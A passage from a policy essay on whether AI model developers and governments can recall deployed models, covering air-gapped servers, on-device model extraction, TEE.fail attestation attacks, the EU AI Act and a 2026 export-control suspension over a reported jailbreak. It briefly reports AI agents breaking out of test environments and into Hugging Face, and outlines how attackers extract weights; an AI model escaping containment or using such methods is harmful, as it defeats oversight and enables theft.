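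These measures are meant to stop theft, and they don't let Google send a recall to an offline server. When Google releases a new version of Gemini, the customer can connect the server briefly over a private line. For customers who never allow a connection, Cirrascale collects the old server, erases it and delivers another. Google could use either occasion to withdraw a model, but the customer decides when that occasion comes.

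Driggers did not explain how an isolated server gets its model back after a power cut. Google could refuse any restart that requires a new key from Google, but not if the server keeps an encrypted copy of the model and can unlock it alone.

A vendor can require deletion by contract. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud Hosted Service Specific Terms*, which cover an isolated version of the platform, require customers to stop using the software and delete all copies when their subscription ends. A customer who ignored this would breach the contract, but the software could keep working.

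Some customers choose an air-gapped system because its vendor can't interfere. The Indian telecom company Airtel sells Google's isolated platform to defense and government organizations. In TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*, Airtel advertises that the platform runs independently of Google Cloud, which it calls operational sovereignty. Airtel's staff manage the platform on site. A short lease would take away much of the independence these customers are paying for.

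### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI said researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network that year, and by 28 August it was running OpenAI's latest o-series models, according to insideHPC's *Los Alamos Lab Launches Frontier AI Models on Venado Supercomputer* (2025).

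OpenAI probably can't revoke these models by itself. Classified networks normally have no connection to the internet, so the company couldn't send a stop order or refuse an online renewal. Any lease would have to work from inside the laboratory, and whether one exists doesn't seem to be public. Without one, OpenAI would have to ask the government to delete the weights, and the government could say no.

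The chance of a leak is probably low, however, because the laboratory screens the people who can reach Venado and guards the building. A recall might miss the copy at Los Alamos completely, which would make m 100% in the formula for surviving copies, but e, the share of copies that have escaped, would probably stay at zero. This is acceptable to a developer worried about criminals getting the model, but it doesn't help one that wants to stop the laboratory from using it.

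### Models inside phone apps

Developers were putting encrypted AI models on customers' devices long before chatbots. Many phone apps contain small models that recognize faces, read bank cards or check that the camera is pointed at a live person instead of a photograph. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained such models. In 602 of these (41%), the model was not encrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy it.

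Encryption did little to protect the models. Sun and colleagues deliberately built a simple tool to find out what an attacker without great skill could do. It searched the phone's memory for the decrypted model while the app was running, and it extracted models from 66% of the protected apps. Many apps used the same model from an outside supplier, so 18 extracted models affected 347 apps.

The apps could not easily have used phones' trusted execution environments, because more than half of the apps ran their models on the graphics processor, which those environments couldn't use efficiently. The decrypted models therefore sat in ordinary memory.

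Suppliers could only partly revoke these models. Some checked an app's license before releasing the decryption key. A supplier that ran this check on its own server could refuse the key, but one whose check ran entirely on the phone would have needed a new version of the app to do so. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies used the same license, including one license that 12 companies shared, which suggests that some suppliers weren't enforcing their licenses closely. No license check could affect a model that someone had already extracted.

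These figures are several years old and don't measure how well current phones protect their models. They do show that encrypting a model on the disk doesn't protect it if the vendor leaves it exposed in memory.

### What confidential computing costs in speed

Confidential computing on GPUs removes the obstacle that phone developers faced, and it slows a model only a little. The GPU calculates at its normal speed, but encrypting data moving between the main processor and the GPU, or between GPUs, adds a delay, as does the extra work of starting each job. A server that gives its GPUs many small jobs usually slows down more than one that groups requests into large batches.

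*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

In NVIDIA's own test, on the more recent B300, larger batches of requests did not always reduce the performance loss. The company ran a large open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, under fourteen combinations of input length and number of simultaneous requests, and the loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%. With short inputs, it rose from 2.0% at four simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128, then fell to 4.6% at 256.

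How the customer configures the software can matter more than the chip. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of about 1–3% on the B200 with carefully configured software, but 30–40% with the default settings. To match 100 unprotected GPUs, a customer would need about 103 if the loss is 3%, and 154 if it is 35%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both companies have an interest in low figures. But Chrapek and Copik's independent result from ETH Zurich is also below 10%.

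A busy site should still keep some spare capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

### The attacks of 2025

Hardware security is a bigger problem for licensed runtimes than speed. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that breaks the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors.

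The attack exposed the secret keys that these processors use to protect data. In some cases it also exposed attestation keys, which sign the reports meant to prove that a machine is trustworthy. The researchers extracted the keys from fully updated machines that Intel's checks still rated as trusted, according to The Hacker News (2025). With those keys they could also defeat the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs and run AI software without it while the machine still passed attestation.

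An attacker needs physical access to the server to place a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also has to control the core of the operating system, and the attack takes three minutes. CyberInsider reported that the equipment cost the researchers less than $1,000, partly because they bought some of it secondhand.

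TEE.fail exploits Intel's and AMD's deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data stored in the same place always looks the same after encryption. Someone who watches the memory traffic can recognize repeated values and gradually learn what they are. Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier, but they worked on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail was the first to work on its successor, DDR5, so buying a newer server was no longer a defense.

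Intel and AMD published advisories, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. That decision is easier to defend for a cloud data center, where the customer rents a machine and the attacker would have to be a dishonest technician or an intruder. In a licensed runtime, the likely attacker is the customer, who owns the server. The customer controls its operating system and can open the case, so both conditions for the attack are met from the first day.

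A customer with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. The developer's server would accept the attestation report and release the decryption key. The customer would then have the unencrypted weights and could keep using them after the lease ended.

The developer could refuse reports signed with a stolen key, but only if it knew about the theft. It could also make tampering harder, perhaps with the lockout that Driggers described, although he didn't say whether the lockout would detect a device attached to the memory.

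Some attacks don't involve the attestation key. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing the encrypted data.

A developer could instead put its model only on machines guarded by someone it trusts. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. They would divide the system into isolated parts and connect some of them through data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND believes developers could build such sites now with proven technology, but concedes that the limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A model in an ordinary bank's or hospital's own server room would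 not have this level of protection.

### Why one extraction ends the recall

All customers of a licensed model have the same weights. The developer can encrypt each customer's copy with a different key, but the decrypted weights are identical. If one customer extracts them, the resulting file works without a key, attestation or lease. That customer can give it to all the others and to people who never had a license.

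The developer can still stop the original installations by refusing to renew the leases. Every licensed machine that nobody has tampered with will then shut down on schedule, and m will fall to zero. But e is no longer zero, and any customer who wants to keep the model can switch to the outside copy. The same problem defeated AACS, although a studio could at least use new keys to protect its next film, which was a different work. The developer's next model may do everything the leaked one did, so protecting it doesn't undo the harm from the leak.

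The risk of a leak grows with the number of sites that hold the weights. If each site has a 1% chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 18% with 20 sites and more than 99% with 500. A published attack such as TEE.fail would raise the risk at every site.

A developer that limits its customers to a few well-guarded sites can therefore keep a model recallable for much longer than one that sells to any company with its own servers. It could also watermark each customer's copy, as Mistral did, which might discourage leaks but wouldn't let the developer recall a leaked copy.

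Licensed runtimes also make distillation harder to notice, because customers run the model on their own premises to keep their requests private. The developer could have the runtime limit daily requests, and the customer couldn't remove the limit without failing attestation. But a limit low enough to prevent distillation might also be too low for a customer with thousands of employees.

### Chips that need a renewed license

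People who steal a model still need chips to run it, and some proposals would build the license check into the chips. A chip would check for a signed license, valid for a set time or number of calculations, and would slow down or stop if nobody renewed it.

Such a chip could affect even an outside copy, which no licensed runtime can do. But the chip can't easily tell which model it is running, so refusing the license would also stop everything else the owner uses the chip for. Chips already in use lack the necessary circuits, and a thief could keep using them for years. The license server would also be a target. If chips renewed a 30-day license every ten days, an attacker who kept the server offline for a month would stop all of them.

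In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), NVIDIA rejected built-in controls of this kind. It pointed out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, and argued that a way to disable them remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip introduced by the US National Security Agency in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to get the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and its existence reduced people's trust in the technology. NVIDIA also rejected a comparison with remotely erasing a lost phone, because that is an optional feature the owner controls.

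The objection is strongest against a secret switch. It is weaker when the buyer knows about the license and agrees to it, much as customers accept Google's 30-minute heartbeat. But consent wouldn't remove the danger of a single point of failure. Someone who stole the key that signs the licenses could issue them to anybody, just as people with the leaked HDCP master key could issue valid keys for video equipment.

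American lawmakers have taken up a more limited measure. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some means of tracking their location or monitoring inventories, so that sellers can't divert them to countries such as China. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that it doesn't require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.)

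In November 2026, the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that negotiators had made few changes, so the kill-switch clause has probably survived. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

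NVIDIA and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. In the week of Scott's decision, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for government audits. The software may help officials find a smuggled chip, but it doesn't let anyone stop the chip or the model running on it.

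### Weights with a missing part

Another proposal would let a developer publish most of a model and still keep some control over it. Before release, the developer would alter the weights so that they produce nonsense without an extra component, such as a small set of corrections. The developer would keep this component on its own server or inside a trusted execution environment, and would recall the model by withdrawing the component.

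This works only if the component is very expensive to replace. An attacker can use any substitute that makes the model work again, even if its numbers differ from the originals. If Microsoft's researchers had held back 1% of the largest WizardLM-2 model, an attacker would have had to train about 1.4 billion numbers, with nearly 140 billion others already in place. That would probably cost far less than training the whole model. A licensed user could also record the component's responses to many inputs and train a substitute on them, a form of distillation.

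A fair test would give skilled attackers the published weights, ordinary access to the component and a realistic budget, and measure how much of the model's ability they could restore. Showing that the model fails without its component would not be enough, because an attacker would begin by retraining the model.

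## Who can order a recall

A vendor that can delete or change its copies remotely may be forced to do so. In 2008, Zittrain gave this as one reason a company might change a product after the sale in a way its customers disliked. Police don't go from house to house seizing bootleg concert recordings, but a court can order one vendor to alter every device it has sold. Zittrain thought a court could order video recorder makers to delete a defamatory program, or only the offending scene, and that the same could happen to e-books.

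Amazon deleted *1984* in 2009 without a court order. Peter Brantley of the Internet Archive, a digital library, told The Register at the time that other circumstances might force the company to delete books again, whatever it promised. The later settlement included an exception that allowed Amazon to delete books under a court order.

Zittrain also worried that a tether built for a country with independent courts would work just as well for a government without them. He pointed to the calling program Skype, whose Chinese partner had agreed to censor words such as "Dalai Lama" in text messages. His other worry was that a regulator with stronger means of enforcement would also enforce its misreadings of the law more effectively.

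### Apps removed under government pressure

Apple has removed apps after pressure from very different governments. In October 2019, during the protests in Hong Kong, it took down HKmap.live, an app people used to mark where police and protesters were. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, had accused Apple of helping rioters. Apple said it had verified with the Hong Kong police that people were using the app to ambush officers and to prey on residents where no police were nearby. The developer said there was no evidence for this, and American lawmakers from both parties urged Apple to reverse the decision.

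On 17 September 2021, the first day of Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A Russian court had declared Navalny's organizations extremist that June. Officials had called the app illegal election interference and had reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Apple told the developers that the app contained content illegal in Russia. Navalny's ally Ivan Zhdanov called the removal political censorship.

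In the American case, Apple removed ICEBlock from its App Store on 2 October 2025, citing information from law enforcement about safety risks. The app let people report sightings of agents from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, to other users nearby. Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded the removal because the app put agents at risk for doing their jobs. Joshua Aaron, the developer, compared ICEBlock to map apps that let drivers report speed traps, and said the Constitution protected it as speech. In December he sued, arguing that officials had unlawfully coerced Apple.

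Zittrain was right that governments would go to the company instead of its users. But Apple only delisted these apps, although it had said publicly in 2008 that it could remove programs from customers' iPhones. The apps stayed on phones that already had them, and HKmap.live's website stayed up. The governments may have wanted only to keep the apps from spreading, which mattered most to Russia on an election weekend.

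Apple also presented the removals of HKmap.live and ICEBlock as decisions under its own rules, which makes them hard to challenge. A court can review a formal order, but Aaron, ICEBlock's developer, first has to show that Apple's apparently voluntary decision was really the government's.

### Recall in the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once the provider has made it available to the organizations that use it. The Act uses a separate term, withdrawal, for measures that stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, which is closer to delisting.

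The word "aims" matters for downloaded models, because a developer that asked every known user to delete the weights would be taking a measure aimed at ending the model's use, even if most users ignored the request. The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, not the models inside them.

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the Union. The clause on recalls doesn't repeat that condition. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of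 its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about the security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and a request under Article 93 can follow.

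The Commission asked its security questions after AI agents had broken out of their test environments. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and the Commission pointed out that it could have models recalled in extreme cases. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was still reviewing replies, some from Chinese companies. The questions were requests for information and did not establish that anyone had broken the law.

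Arab 48 adds that an open license doesn't by itself exempt a developer from the Act. The Commission could therefore request the recall of an open-weight model, but the developer could do little more than delist it and ask users to stop using it. The Commission can fine a company based outside the EU or cut off its access to the European market, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Neither penalty would delete the copies users have already downloaded.

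National authorities have a narrower power over high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 83* covers paperwork faults, such as a missing declaration of conformity. If the provider doesn't correct the fault in time, the authority must restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, among others, how they keep such apps from spreading (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). As with ICEBlock, the regulator turned to the companies that control distribution, but here it could rely on a published law.

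### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to build in the ability to recall their largest models. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and used a very large amount of computing power, a developer would have needed the means to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

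Under the bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and any copies of the model or modified versions that the developer controlled. Legislators had narrowed the duty after open-source developers objected that nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. A company that published its weights would therefore have complied by shutting down its own machines, even if downloaded copies kept running.

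Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it judged models by their size and cost, ignoring whether people used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but contains no shutdown duty.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress proposed requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models in response to severe risks (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The US government had already forced a shutdown without such a law.

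### The letter of 12 June 2026

The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m., before it sent the letter, and cited a national security threat but gave no details, a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes from that call to take down the models, so the deadline passed nearly three hours before the letter arrived.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

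Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a license, with immediate effect. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

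The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's country. The rule exempts permanent residents, so to apply the letter exactly, Anthropic would have had to know its users' immigration status as well as their nationality.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of specific countries, including China and Russia. The letter, however, applied to the whole world, including American allies.

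The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, or what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation about its motives by publicly disclosing what the threat was, what remedy it wanted, and whether other companies' models raised the same concern.

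### The case for the order and the case against it

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". He thought a bypass was serious by any definition if it let people operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic had warned that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so officials could reasonably take a hole in those safeguards seriously.

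Officials had other reasons for distrust. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

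A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that some weeks earlier the government had asked the company to cut off a global telecom firm, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. That was also a recall, aimed at one customer, and it required no legal order. It was much easier to carry out than the order of 12 June because Anthropic knew which account to close.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious, but it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wrote that this should happen through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order was none of those things. Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days before. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as wanting outside assessments to establish the danger, along with protections against "political favoritism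 or arbitrary decisions".

Some of the order's harshest critics agreed with Anthropic that officials should be able to order a recall. *The Once and Future Fable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, dismisses the supposed jailbreak as a request to "fix this code", yet concludes that the White House must be able to demand that a model like Fable go offline. The dispute was therefore more about what officials must prove before ordering a recall than about whether they should have that power.

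In a real emergency, a slow process could make a recall come too late. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the government's best argument, which is to stop the export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is more reasonable for a hosted model than for a printed book, because the developer can restore the model in a day if the officials were wrong. But acting first is a temporary measure only if someone independent reviews the order soon afterwards. In June, Anthropic instead had to negotiate with the officials who had issued the order.

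Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) shows how loose the standard was. One way to meet it was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, which may not be achievable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that otherwise a change of attitude at the company might be enough.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The legal dispute depends on what Anthropic exports when someone abroad types a question and receives an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether Anthropic exports the model. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

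The department had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, that remote use of software was a service its rules did not cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked the power it used five months later.

The government could answer that access to a model amounts to release, because users can distill the model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review points to a counterexample in the export rules, under which giving a foreigner in the United States a program in object code, the form a computer runs, isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning,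 a model's answer probably isn't a release just because it could be used for distillation.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more favorable to the government and called its authority plausible. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore be an export itself. This theory supports restricting dangerous answers better than it supports banning all of them. To justify the ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers. And Lutnick's letter restricts the models, without mentioning individual answers.

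Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, was more concerned about the habit the order might start than about the order itself. If officials make policy through private letters, the letters can add up to a rule that nobody outside the government had a chance to comment on.

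No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to set the directive aside (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). A government may therefore avoid having to defend a recall in court if it reverses the recall within weeks.

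A separate dispute suggests a ruling would have been hard to predict. In February the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the measures were illegal punishment for criticism (Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

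### Compliance without an order

The letter also influenced companies that did not receive it. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter turned this into mandatory preclearance, with no published criteria. According to Mondaq, on 26 June, when the government first let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, another developer limited the launch of its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

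A person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and added that companies would not cross the White House. When the government lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). No American statute required such approval before a model went on sale. Apple had similarly removed ICEBlock on an official's demand, with no order for a court to review.

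### What an order can reach

A recall order goes to a company or person, so it can achieve only what the recipient is able to do. The table applies this to the main ways of distributing a model.

| How people use the model | Who must carry out the order | What the order can end | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an endpoint | The developer and its cloud partners | All access, within hours | Earlier answers and models trained on them |
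| Licensed runtime with an online lease | The developer, by refusing renewals | Use at every site when the leases expire | Any copy a customer has extracted |
| Licensed runtime on an isolated network | The customer, unless a lease expires locally | Use at sites that cooperate | Copies at sites that don't |
| Downloaded weights | Download sites, then each holder | New downloads from those sites | Existing copies, and sites in other countries |

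A government can shut down a licensed model in another country by giving an order to the company that supplies it. If the US government ordered Google to stop accepting the heartbeat from a connected Gemini server in Singapore, the model there would shut down within about half an hour, even if Singapore's government objected. A foreign agency that fears this has a good reason to buy the air-gapped version. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the US government holds the copies of OpenAI's models and would have to carry out the recall itself.

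American export law fits these arrangements in almost the reverse order of how easily they can be recalled. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of an exportable technology, but a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers. Controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix a jailbreak. Access through an endpoint is the easiest to cut off, but it is doubtful that the law covers it. Weights that anyone may download are probably exempt, because the rules don't cover software that its maker has published.

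To recall downloaded weights, a government would have to search house to house, which Zittrain thought tethering would make unnecessary. It could still order large companies to stop running the model for paying customers, which would matter for models too big for most people's own machines. The US government could give that order to American companies that serve Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, but not to Moonshot in Beijing or to hosts in countries that see no reason to comply.

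## What recallability costs users, researchers and developers

Recalls are rare, but a vendor that wants to be able to make one has to prepare before it knows whether it will need to. It withholds files from its customers, keeps a connection to them and sometimes monitors what they do. These measures burden all users to some extent, including the great majority who never lose a copy or an account.

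### What buyers think they own

Amazon's customers in 2009 thought they had bought *1984*. To find out how common that belief is, Perzanowski and Hoofnagle built a fictional online shop, MediaShop, for *What We Buy When We "Buy Now"* (2017). They showed it to 1,299 American internet users who had recently bought digital books, music or films, or planned to. Each person picked a best seller from a short list and saw one of four product pages. One offered a physical copy with the usual "Buy Now" button. The other three offered a digital copy with "Buy Now", with "License Now", or with a short notice listing what the buyer could and could not do with the file.

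Of the 333 people who saw "Buy Now" on a digital copy, 83% thought they would own it and 86% thought they could keep it for as long as they wanted. More than 40% thought they could lend it or give it away, which nearly every license forbids. The digital pages all linked to the shop's terms of use, but only 14 of the 970 people who saw those pages clicked the link. "License Now" corrected some of the false beliefs, and the short notice corrected considerably more.

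Manne and Turkewitz (2017) objected in *Understanding ownership and property in the Digital Age* that the study doesn't examine what it means to own something. In *Truthiness on the Market*, Perzanowski called their critique "laughably inaccurate" and pointed out that the survey measured what consumers understand. The objection has some merit for the 83% figure, because ownership has no single meaning, and Perzanowski and Hoofnagle treat that answer as a general impression that can't be right or wrong. It is weaker for the 86% figure, because whether a seller can take a book back is a question of fact, and most of these people got it wrong.

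Sellers seldom recall digital books, so most buyers will keep theirs, but buyers can't weigh the risk of a recall when they choose between a digital copy and a printed one. Many people in Perzanowski and Hoofnagle's survey said they would pay more for a file they could lend, resell or use on any device. Perzanowski and Hoofnagle did not ask what people would pay for protection from a recall. They found that people denied those other uses would be more likely to turn to streaming services or to BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. A seller that restricts its files too tightly may therefore send some customers to copies it can't recall.

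California has tried to correct the misunderstanding by regulating the word "buy". Under AB 2426, in force since January 2025, a shop may use that word for a digital book, film, song, game or app only if it explains what the customer is getting. California Code's *Section 17500.6* (2024) allows two ways to do this. The shop can have the customer acknowledge at each purchase that they are receiving a license, that restrictions apply, and that the shop may revoke access if it loses its own rights to the work. Or it can display a clear statement that "buying" means getting a license, with a link to the full terms.

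Shops will probably prefer the statement because it doesn't require an extra click, but it doesn't have to mention revocation. It is also closer to MediaShop's "License Now" button than to the short notice that worked better, and hardly anyone in the experiment followed the link to the terms.

The law exempts subscriptions, free goods and anything the seller can't take back, such as a file the customer can download permanently and use offline. A shop that sells a file outright can therefore say "buy" without explanation only if it can't recall the file. Most people who pay for a chatbot subscribe to it, so the law probably changes little for AI models. Plaintiffs' lawyers have begun to use the law in class actions, including one against the games retailer GameStop, according to *Selling Digital Goods in California?*, a guide by the law firm Stradling.

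### What customers lost with Fable 5

A business that builds its work around a hosted model can lose the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026. The model had been popular from the start. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a service that routes companies' requests to many developers' models, reports that in its first four days Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8.

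Most companies had only been testing the model, however, and few had built it into their products, so the research firm Forrester, in *Total Recall*, thought substantial harm to businesses unlikely. Security teams had more to lose. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find software flaws before attackers could, and that the suspension left them less time to do so. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", but did not put a figure on the loss.

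The suspension also made it possible to measure what programmers lost. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally records which model helped to write each change to a program. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used these records to identify people who had worked with Fable 5 and compare them with other Claude Code users. The government had set the dates, so the loss of the model did not depend on how anyone's work was going. Any other cause of the results would have had to affect only Fable 5's users, begin on 12 June and end on 1 July.

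The researchers concluded that the higher-scoring model did not get more work done. Many of Fable 5's users had moved to Opus 4.8, so the result suggests that a recall has little effect on programmers' output when the developer still offers a good substitute. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer had to withdraw all its models at once, and it doesn't cover security teams, for whom one missed flaw may matter more than the number of changes they make.

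Forrester advises companies to list every program that depends on a particular model and to test a replacement before they need it. This costs money even if no model is ever recalled, because models behave differently and a company may have to redesign its software to work with two.

### GPT-4o and the preservation of old models

People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for paying subscribers.

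OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Withdrawing a model hurts people who are attached to it, but their attachment could also delay a necessary withdrawal. OpenAI had rolled back an update in April 2025 because it made GPT-4o too flattering, and some users may have liked the model for that flattery.

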